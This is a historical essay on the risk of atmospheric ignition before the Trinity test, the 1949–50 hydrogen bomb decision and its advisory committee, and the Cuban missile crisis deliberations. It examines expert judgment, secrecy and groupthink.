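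Teller asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and took it to his superior, Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who directed the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday at a lake house in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to the summer of 1942, while *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023) gives July 1943. The earlier date fits Bethe's account better, since he remembered Oppenheimer going soon after Teller raised the question. Compton later wrote that he and Oppenheimer thought they would need further experiments to rule out the danger.

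While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures and concluded that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. Compton was the nearest thing the Berkeley group had to a check, but according to Bethe he never saw these calculations or the better ones that Konopinski did later, so he had to take the group's answer on trust.

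### What they knew before the test

People usually cite the Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, 13 months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly place the report before the test.

The physicists had Bethe's 1942 estimate and Konopinski's more detailed work at Los Alamos, which Bethe thought settled the question well before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote an unpublished report in 1943. Its reasoning was probably much like that of LA-602, but it isn't clear how closely the two match. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had to work it out from theory.

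In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist on the project, that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a reason to make the old risk look large by comparison. Even so, the letter suggests he did not think the earlier calculations had shown the danger to be nil.

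On the day of the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the wartime research effort, heard the joke a few minutes before the explosion. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Why the air could not burn

Fusion would spread through the air only if each newly heated region gained energy from the reactions faster than it lost energy to its surroundings. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates.

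The three physicists first estimated how much energy nitrogen fusion would release. Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. Two of them can then form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a fast helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. Wherever the physicists were unsure, they followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that every fusion released this full amount, although some would release less, and that any two nuclei fast enough to overcome their repulsion would fuse whenever they touched.

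The hot region loses energy mainly through its electrons. Hot nuclei transfer energy to the electrons around them, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes and the region cools.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" defines the safety factor as the ratio of the energy the heated region loses to the energy it gains. If the factor is above 1, the fire dies out. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures, but it falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. The paper calls this shrinking margin the one "disquieting feature" of its results.

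A bomb could not heat the air to anywhere near that point. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. The hot region would also need a radius of about 57 metres, because alpha particles travel that far through air before they stop, and most would carry their energy out of a smaller region. LA-602 estimates that heating a ball of air that size to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material, if all the energy went into the air. A kilogram of completely fissioned material releases roughly as much energy as the Trinity bomb did, so this would have taken about 1.5 million Trinity bombs. By LA-602's estimate, at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for heating the air in this way, which raises the number to about 150 million or more.

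They also considered a reaction whose products stop within about 7 metres, which would need a much smaller ball. This reaction releases less energy, so energy loss exceeds gain by a safer margin. In a very large ball, X-rays would hit more electrons on their way out and take more energy from them, which adds to the margin.

The report's wording is less confident than this may suggest. Its abstract, reproduced in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, calls a self-propagating chain of reactions not "likely", then a few lines later calls it impossible. The report notes that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy turns into radiation. Its last page allows for a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way. Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres, it adds, might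 have catastrophic effects worldwide. The report calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no experiments behind it.

The government did some of that work in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, the experimenters weren't told directly why the measurements were needed. Fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion under any circumstances. These results, all obtained after 1945, are the best evidence that the wartime physicists were right.

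### Compton's three in a million

The most famous number in the story, a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, may not be real. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In Nautilus's retelling, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance was below that number, and the scientists' estimate was lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

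There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. Nautilus observes that many of Compton's quotes in her article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises the question of how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. The calculation in LA-602 also doesn't support her odds of three in a million, because it compares two rates of energy flow and gives a safety factor rather than a probability. To get those odds from a safety factor of 1.6, somebody would have had to estimate how likely the calculation was to be wrong, and there is no sign that anyone did.

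Compton's reported words also conflict with the limit of three in a million. He is supposed to have said that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending humanity, and someone who meant that literally would not have accepted any chance above zero.

### Ord's criticism and the case for the physicists

The philosopher Toby Ord credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously, which he thinks some scientific teams would not have done. But he makes three complaints in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Wartime secrecy kept anyone outside the project from reviewing the calculations, so they received less outside scrutiny than a typical academic paper. The physicists also wanted the bomb to work, for their country's sake, which made them vulnerable to motivated reasoning. Finally, it was arguably not up to one nation,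 let alone a handful of scientists, to decide for everyone else that the checking had been good enough.

The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the scientists. Some of the best minds of their generation looked for ways their own device could go wrong, did the calculations and reviewed them together during a wartime race. The essay calls this admirable but grants that Ord may be right that nobody should ever bet the fate of the world.

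In 1976 Bethe wrote that ignition of the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He later called the idea "absolute nonsense" and told Horgan that he had been completely certain at the Trinity test. He was worried that morning that the initiator, a component he had helped to design, might fail and leave the bomb a dud.

He was right about the physics, but it is harder to say whether he was justified in being so sure in 1945, since he had no measurements of nitrogen fusion. He said in a 1982 interview that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute". An expert's first impression is some evidence, but people who expect a particular answer tend to check their calculations less carefully when they get it.

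Bethe challenged Teller's figures within days and Teller gave way, so dissent inside the group worked. But Bethe, Teller and Konopinski had been in the same room at Berkeley and were working for the same project. Ord suggests that, even in secret, the project could have set up a "red team" to make the best case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists to tackle the problem without seeing the first group's reasoning. Three years passed between Teller's question and the test, so there was time for both.

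### Castle Bravo

In 1954, American weapons scientists made a serious mistake about a fusion reaction. On 1 March they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They expected a yield of about 5 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers assumed that only the lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. According to Ord, the lithium-7 released more energy than the lithium-6. He argues that the scientists had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and knew more about fusion by then. Because they still got it wrong, he doubts that the chance of a major error in the earlier calculation was below 1%.

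The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the Bravo team wanted a best estimate of the yield, whereas LA-602 sought an upper limit and deliberately exaggerated the danger. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy gain by a factor of three, as the Bravo designers underestimated their yield, the lowest safety factor would have dropped from 1.6 to about 0.5, and air at 100 billion degrees could have burned. But no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The shortfall was a factor of a million or more, so a threefold error would have made little difference to it.

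The Bravo designers left a reaction out of their model, and a safety margin doesn't protect against a process nobody has thought of. Wiescher and Langanke mention that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also missed a reaction, in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. It couldn't set the air on fire, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

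### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. When experts calculate a tiny risk, the result holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is flawed. The full risk is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

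Take Compton's supposed figure of 3 in a million as the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. These percentages are only for illustration. Then

P(X) = 0.000003 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000103.

The total is about 1 in 10,000, some 34 times the original figure, and about 97% of it comes from the second term. It would therefore still be about 1 in 10,000 even if Compton never named a threshold, or if Bethe was right that a sound calculation gives zero.

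The result depends heavily on the two guesses.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total risk | Compared with 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1,003 in a million | 334 times |
| 1% | 1% | 103 in a million | 34 times |
| 0.1% | 1% | 13 in a million | 4.3 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 4 in a million | 1.3 times |

Some evidence supports the first column. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Physicists are presumably more careful with a calculation on which the world may depend, but probably not thousands of times more careful. A safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York, contained a significant flaw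 in its reasoning that went unnoticed for five years while the machine was running, although the collider was harmless.

Nobody has good evidence for the values in the second column, which makes the formula easy to misuse. If a flaw in the argument meant a 50% chance of ignition, the risk would be huge. But for the air to burn, LA-602 would have had to be wrong about both the balance of energy and how much air a bomb can heat. An error in one would most likely not have affected the other, so 1% looks too high for the final version of the argument. It is more defensible for 1942, when the physicists had only a first estimate and no data.

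One objection to the formula is that it seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to cause disaster, so dropping it is no more likely to be disastrous than holding on to it. For the bomb in 1942, there was a plausible mechanism, proposed by one of the world's leading physicists. *Probing the Improbable* also explains that a second, independent argument can greatly reduce doubt about the first. If a separate team had also had a 1% chance of error, both would have been wrong only once in 10,000 times, and the total risk in the example would fall from 103 in a million to about 4. If the second team shared the first team's mistake half the time, the risk would fall only to about 53 in a million. Ord's second team would therefore reduce the risk much more if it worked separately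 from the first.

The same issue came up with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the danger spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable, so a number like this is an estimate of the risk if the argument behind it is right, and is little help in judging how far to trust that argument.

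### Who was entitled to accept the risk

Better checking would have answered Ord's first two complaints but not his third, which raises the value question of whether winning the war sooner was worth the risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in the early 1940s. A 3 in a million chance of killing them all is equivalent, on average, to about 7,000 deaths, not counting future generations.

The usual defence is that the physicists were racing Germany and could not consult anyone. This is a strong argument for 1942, when a public discussion would have told the enemy what they were working on. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Japan was still fighting, but the fear of a German bomb, which had persuaded Compton and Oppenheimer to press on, no longer applied. Secrecy also kept the question from Allied scientists and politicians who posed no threat, and classified work on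 AI now raises the same problem.

One outsider objected after the war. In March 1946, before the United States tested an atomic bomb under water, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the explosion might set off fusion in the sea. Bridgman studied materials under high pressure and admitted he knew little about nuclear physics. But he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He especially feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how flimsy the evidence for safety was. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, and may have prompted LA-602, though it isn't clear that it changed the tests.

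Telling a head of state about the danger would not have guaranteed a better decision. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and got no definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect of the Earth turning into a glowing star, but also joked about it. The Germans never pursued a bomb with much conviction, mainly because their scientists doubted that they could finish one in time. Hitler was better informed about this danger than most Allied politicians seem to have been, but his knowledge of it did not provide a democratic check.

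Bethe and his colleagues correctly concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they never asked anyone outside the project how much risk was acceptable. The US government at least consulted an advisory committee in 1949 before deciding whether to build the hydrogen bomb.

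## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear weapons programme, had an advisory committee of nine scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight members met that October, and all eight advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Three months later, after a seven-minute meeting, President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

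### The Soviet bomb and the campaign for the Super

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American plane picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Los Alamos had assumed the Soviets would not have a bomb until 1952, though physicists had been predicting one about five years after Hiroshima. The under secretary of state told the Cabinet that the country was now in "a straight race with the Russians".

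According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), hardly anyone was working on the Super at the time. Teller later counted three senior physicists, including himself, who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a total of 11 months. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five Atomic Energy commissioners, proposed an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the atomic bomb. He took his memo to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and made sure that Truman heard of it too.

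Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, told McMahon a few days later that the Soviets might already be ahead. Their evidence was weak: Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an authority on light elements, and a country with few atomic bombs had every reason to skip to the next weapon. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, admitted to his staff that their ignorance of Soviet efforts was "nearly complete" and concluded that they should go as fast as they could.

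### What the committee advised

The committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The design it considered used an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with the help of tritium, a still heavier form that ignites more easily. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, with no upper limit. Tritium was scarce and had to be made in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium, so each Super would leave the country with fewer of the atomic bombs it already knew how to build.

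The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously told the Commission that an all-out effort to build the Super would be wrong "at the present moment". It asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement. Its members still supported other work on nuclear weapons. They wanted more material for atomic bombs, more work on battlefield weapons, and a "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel inside it, so research on fusion would have continued.

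They disagreed about whether to renounce the Super unconditionally, and explained their positions in two annexes. Six members signed the majority annex:

- James Conant, the president of Harvard
- Oppenheimer
- Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech
- Cyril Smith, a metallurgist
- Hartley Rowe, an engineer
- Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Laboratories

They wrote that the United States should never build the Super because its "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that owning it would turn world opinion against the country. They argued that if the Soviets built and used one, the United States could do comparable damage with its atomic bombs. They also thought that holding back would set an example that might limit "the totality of war".

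The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect any test of such a weapon. Galison and Bernstein point out that a conditional pledge implies America would need the Super if the Soviets built one, yet Fermi and Rabi also said that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation.

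### Eight signatures, but not eight separate judgments

The members were independent advisers to the Commission. They had no evident stake in stopping the Super, most had supported slow work on it since 1947, and they told the government plainly what they thought. But they were much less independent of one another. Seven of the eight had served together for nearly three years, Rowe had worked under both Conant and Oppenheimer during the war, and Rowe and Buckley often deferred to the others.

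Oppenheimer wrote to Conant on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed the majority annex, and he later credited Conant's influence. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, recorded in his diary that on the Saturday Fermi argued that the country must explore the Super, and that Rabi was "completely on [the] other side" from Conant. Both had changed their positions by Sunday. Lilienthal believed that the committee might well have favoured the Super if Conant had not opposed it so firmly.

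The chemist Glenn Seaborg, the only member who missed the weekend meeting, was the only one who did not oppose the weapon. He had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect of building it but could not conclude that the country should refrain. One absentee proves little, and Conant may simply have had the better arguments. But the eight who attended discussed the question together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate judgments would be.

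### From the Commission to the president

The five commissioners split three to two on 9 November. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed the Super. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb. The five disagreed mostly about strategy and values rather than physics. Their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), lists 11 technical premises that they all accepted, including that the bomb had a better than even chance of working, that the Soviets could probably develop one in a comparable time, and that the United States could detect the first Soviet test.

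Strauss tried to settle the matter by sending Smyth three written questions. Smyth answered "yes" when asked whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try. Asked whether America could then risk not having one, he replied, "I don't know." Smyth, who had studied such questions for eight years, also told Truman that he was "keenly aware" of his lack of special competence in them.

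The Commission normally consulted the Pentagon and then decided for itself whether to develop a new weapon. It sent this decision to the president because so much depended on it. Truman asked three men to advise him. Lilienthal was against the hydrogen bomb, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson was for it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson held the deciding vote. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and came away baffled. He asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

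The three met only twice, while others were persuading Truman directly. McMahon sent him a 5,000-word brief. Johnson passed him a paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon. By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the paper made good sense. The opposition on the Commission was also weakening. On 27 January Smyth hinted that he might change sides, and Pike said he no longer knew what his views were.

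On 31 January the three advisers agreed to recommend a programme to find out whether the Super was feasible. Acheson had wanted to add that any decision on production should wait, but he dropped the point when Johnson objected. Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. He wrote in his diary that Johnson wanted to see Truman that day because "the heat was on in the Congress and every hour counted".

Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes, and Truman cut him short when he tried to explain his misgivings. Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb* quotes Truman as asking, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Acheson's assistant for atomic energy gave a more dignified account, in which Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said "we have no choice". The assistant probably heard this from Acheson. Both accounts are consistent with Truman having already made up his mind.

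Coffey also thinks that Truman already knew about Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos physicist who had just confessed to spying for the Soviets. According to Galison and Bernstein, he heard the news only the next day. The January order formally covered feasibility. The paper recommending a wider policy review, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether even that "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". The order largely did prejudge them, because nobody could learn whether the Super worked without building one, as the advisory committee had warned. On 10 March, partly because of Fuchs, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb.

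### What secrecy did

McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, studied the decision in The New York Review of Books (1982) and found that even senior officials were "flying blind". George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, how many it would have in a few years, or how powerful they were, and he never asked. Acheson wanted his advice on whether the country needed a larger bomb, but Kennan could not judge what the Super would add without those numbers.

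A senator accidentally revealed the secret when he mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, but nobody noticed until the *Washington Post* ran the story on 18 November. Truman then forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. Fuller newspaper accounts appeared in January. Truman was furious and pressed for a quick decision before public debate could force one on him. The leaks therefore left less time for deliberation.

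The order also affected the two sides unequally. The advisory committee's members had gone home after their October meeting, and they obeyed it. Lawrence, Teller and Strauss kept making their case privately to powerful people. Rabi later accused them of breaking the rules. Galison and Bernstein defend them on the grounds that Oppenheimer lobbied too, and that scientists without a seat on an official committee had no other way to be heard.

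Elected legislators took part through the Joint Committee and pushed for the bomb. McMahon warned Truman that at least one member would "sound off on the floor" of Congress unless the president approved it. A check on a leader's power can therefore push the leader toward the riskier choice as well as away from it.

The public first took part after the decision. In a poll around the time of the announcement, 73% approved of trying to build the bomb and 18% did not, but respondents were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. In a March poll, 68% wanted to try for international control before going ahead, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. Dean and Strauss had recommended roughly the same course in November, and Fermi and Rabi's position was not far from it. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, implied that open debate might have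 stopped the Super. The polls suggest that debate would more likely have led to an offer to Moscow before going ahead.

Ordinary citizens could not have worked out whether deuterium would burn, but all five commissioners expected a public discussion to be useful. They agreed that it would give away no secrets because the general principles were already widely known. A person's position on the hydrogen bomb did not always predict their position on public debate. The physicist Arthur Compton supported the hydrogen bomb and called for a full public debate. Leo Szilard, also a physicist, opposed the bomb but thought the public was not ready to judge it.

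### How the committee's predictions turned out

Some of the committee's claims were factual, so it is possible to check them.

| The committee's view in October 1949 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A determined effort has a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years | The United States tested one after three years |
| The Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb | The first one was roughly 500 to 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs |
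| Many tests may be necessary to find a design that works | The first full-scale test worked |
| Smaller hydrogen bombs have "no chance" of being an economical alternative to atomic bombs | Compact hydrogen bombs became standard missile warheads |
| It is "by no means certain" that the Soviets will have the weapon within a decade | They tested one after six years |

The main forecast came true partly by luck. In 1950 calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction in the deuterium would die out. The estimated need for tritium also kept growing, and Dean told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach, which used X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density. Earlier designs had relied on heating it. The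 first device of the new kind, code-named Mike, exploded in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 with a force of 10 megatons.

Nobody on the committee could have foreseen that idea, although the committee's forecast assumed an "imaginative" effort. The new design also overturned some of the committee's economic reasoning. In December 1949 DuBridge had calculated that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would destroy about 100 times the area, because area grows with the two-thirds power of energy (1,000^(2/3) = 100). Real targets were not that large, so he reckoned that 30 atomic bombs would do the same job. Each Super would use the material for about eight atomic bombs and have other costs, so he thought it only two or three times more economical for the area destroyed. His estimate no longer held after 1951, because the Super then needed much less of the scarce material.

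Both sides misjudged the Soviets. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, but its yield was only a few hundred kilotons. The Soviets first tested a true superbomb, with a yield of a few megatons, in November 1955. So the committee was too reassuring about the decade, but Lawrence and Alvarez were wrong to fear that the Soviets were ahead. Even the Commission was too pessimistic in assuming that the Soviets would take about as long as the Americans. The Americans needed less than three years from Truman's order, and the Soviets needed nearly six from about the same starting point. Oppenheimer had told Alvarez that the Soviets would not build the Super if the Americans held back. Bundy found no evidence that the Soviets hesitated, and he found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant gave a solid reason to expect them to.

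No test could show whether the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, was evil. McMahon asked how scorching 1,000 square miles with one Super differed morally from doing the same with 143 atomic bombs. DuBridge answered that a good moral position was worth improving and that a bad one was no excuse for making it worse. Teller wrote in March 1950 that the decision whether to build the bomb rested with "the American people and with their chosen representatives", after he had spent months lobbying those representatives in private.

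### Would restraint have been safe?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have continued with the booster and begun a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953.

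In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their superbomb in November 1955, and the Americans would have tested theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would have mattered little, since it usually takes years to get from a prototype to a useful stockpile. York thought the Soviets would more probably have taken until 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike explosion they would have had no proof that a better design existed and no fallout to analyse. Meanwhile, the United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs and a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which it did test in November 1952.

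York also thought a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were in power. He put the chance of a successful agreement well below one half, but thought the possible benefit was worth a small risk.

York's worst case is fairly robust about the Soviets, because it uses their actual date. It is more optimistic about the Americans, who would still have needed to think of compressing the fuel with X-rays. York argued that faster computers and results from the booster would have helped. But if the Americans had taken two years longer to find the idea, the Soviets might have been the only country with superbombs until about 1958. York's case for safety would then have depended entirely on whether atomic bombs were enough to deter them.

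Strauss thought that Truman had acted "in the very nick of time" and that waiting would have left the country at the Soviets' mercy. Bundy called this almost certainly nonsense and found York's technical argument persuasive, but he concluded that Truman chose correctly given how his advisers had presented the issue. Truman could not know the Soviet timetable, and no president could have survived politically if he had renounced the weapon and the Soviets had then seemed to get it first. Coffey adds that the Soviets would have succeeded eventually, so the moral and technical objections could only have delayed the bomb.

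That is a reasonable defence of Truman, but it also shows that the quality of the expert advice mattered little. Once he believed the Soviets could build the Super, arguments about cost, military usefulness or morality were unlikely to change his mind.

The scientists had one informal check, which was to refuse to do the work. Los Alamos had serious trouble recruiting in early 1950. Bethe told its director that the weapon was morally wrong and stayed away. After the Korean War began that June, he and others reluctantly agreed to help, though Bethe still hoped to find that the bomb was impossible. Oppenheimer's frank opposition to the hydrogen bomb became one of the charges against him when the government reviewed his security clearance in 1954, and he lost the clearance.

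### The option nobody studied

Bundy mainly faults Truman for seeing only two choices, racing ahead or giving up the weapon. Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have become a third, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Under a ban, both countries could have continued theoretical work without admitting inspectors, and the United States would very probably have detected a Soviet test.

There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea of a test ban, and they did not press it themselves. The officials who prepared papers for the three-man committee kept to their own agencies' business, but a test ban involved physics, diplomacy and military planning. Truman's naval aide had suggested a staff of people like Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant, who might have connected these subjects, but the government did not appoint one. Bundy suspects that disgust with the lobbying also pushed Oppenheimer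 into flat opposition, when he might have looked for a compromise.

Truman would have lost little by offering Stalin a test ban. Bundy admits that Stalin might well have refused, but a refusal would have given Truman a better answer to his critics than silence. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, took the idea to Acheson, because a ban could prevent the weapon only if it came before the first test. Acheson thought it was too late, and nobody asked Truman to postpone the test.

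## The Cuban missile crisis as the case for small groups

The Cuban missile crisis is the best example for people who want small, well-informed groups to make the gravest decisions. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy's advisers argued for most of a week about the Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, whereas Truman had spent seven minutes with his own advisers before he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. During that week the favoured plan changed from an air attack to a naval blockade. The Soviets withdrew the missiles and there was no war.

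### Seven days in secret

Kennedy heard about the missiles on the morning of 16 October. According to Time, he met 14 handpicked advisers that morning and agreed that the United States would have to bomb the missiles and invade Cuba. If he had needed to act the same day, he would probably have attacked.

Historians call his advisers ExComm, short for the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Kennedy (1962), in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, made himself chairman and named 12 other regular members. They included his brother Robert, the attorney general, and the following officials:

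- Dean Rusk, the secretary of state
- Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense
- Douglas Dillon, the secretary of the treasury
- John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA)
- General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser

The memorandum dates from 22 October, two days after Kennedy chose the blockade. The group that had debated that choice was looser and included visitors such as Dean Acheson, who had advised Truman on the hydrogen bomb.

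They misled reporters to keep the secret, and many of them changed their minds, as University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* describes. By the night of 18 October they seemed to have settled on a blockade. Bundy reopened the question the next morning after a sleepless night. He wanted an air strike because a blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and Acheson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor also wanted one. Robert Kennedy objected that a surprise attack would remind everyone of Pearl Harbor.

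*Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), from Teaching American History, contains the notes of Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer who was there. Meeker asked who would govern Cuba after an air strike, and whether the strike would solve anything if Fidel Castro stayed in power. After a pause, others conceded that an invasion might have to follow. Rusk then had the advisers form two working groups, one for a blockade and one for an air strike, and each group criticised the other's work. The advisers spent about two hours discussing the blockade and little more than half an hour on the air strike. By evening McNamara and others were saying that an air strike could still follow if the blockade failed.

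The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) records the decisive argument on 20 October. Sixteen missiles were already operational. McNamara said that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Taylor replied that this was the last chance to hit the missiles before the Soviets hid them. Kennedy accepted that about 50 might be operational by mid-December if he only blockaded the island. He chose the blockade anyway and ordered forces to be ready to attack the missiles within three days. Taylor told the Joint Chiefs that it was "not one of our better days", according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*.

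The blockade's great advantage was that Kennedy could still bomb Cuba afterwards, whereas he could not undo a bombing. Rusk wanted a pause in which both sides could step back, and that was a good reason to choose the blockade regardless of how the crisis turned out.

### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

Eighteen months earlier, many of the same people had made a very bad decision about Cuba. In April 1961 they let the CIA land a brigade of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Castro, whose forces defeated the brigade within three days. The psychologist Irving Janis asked in *Groupthink* how such intelligent men could have approved the plan.

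Janis gave the name groupthink to what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Because they like and trust their colleagues, they come to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes must be sound, rather than simply going along for fear of punishment. Janis thought the danger was greatest under stress. He listed eight symptoms and found most of them in the Bay of Pigs meetings.

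| Symptom | Janis's evidence from the Bay of Pigs |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Advisers believed they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan began to leak |
| Explaining away warnings | None given; his examples come from Vietnam and Pearl Harbor |
| Unquestioned belief in the group's morality | Senator J. William Fulbright spoke against the plan, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
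| Stereotypes of the enemy | Nobody questioned the CIA's assumptions that Castro's forces were weak and that he could not put down an uprising |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once |
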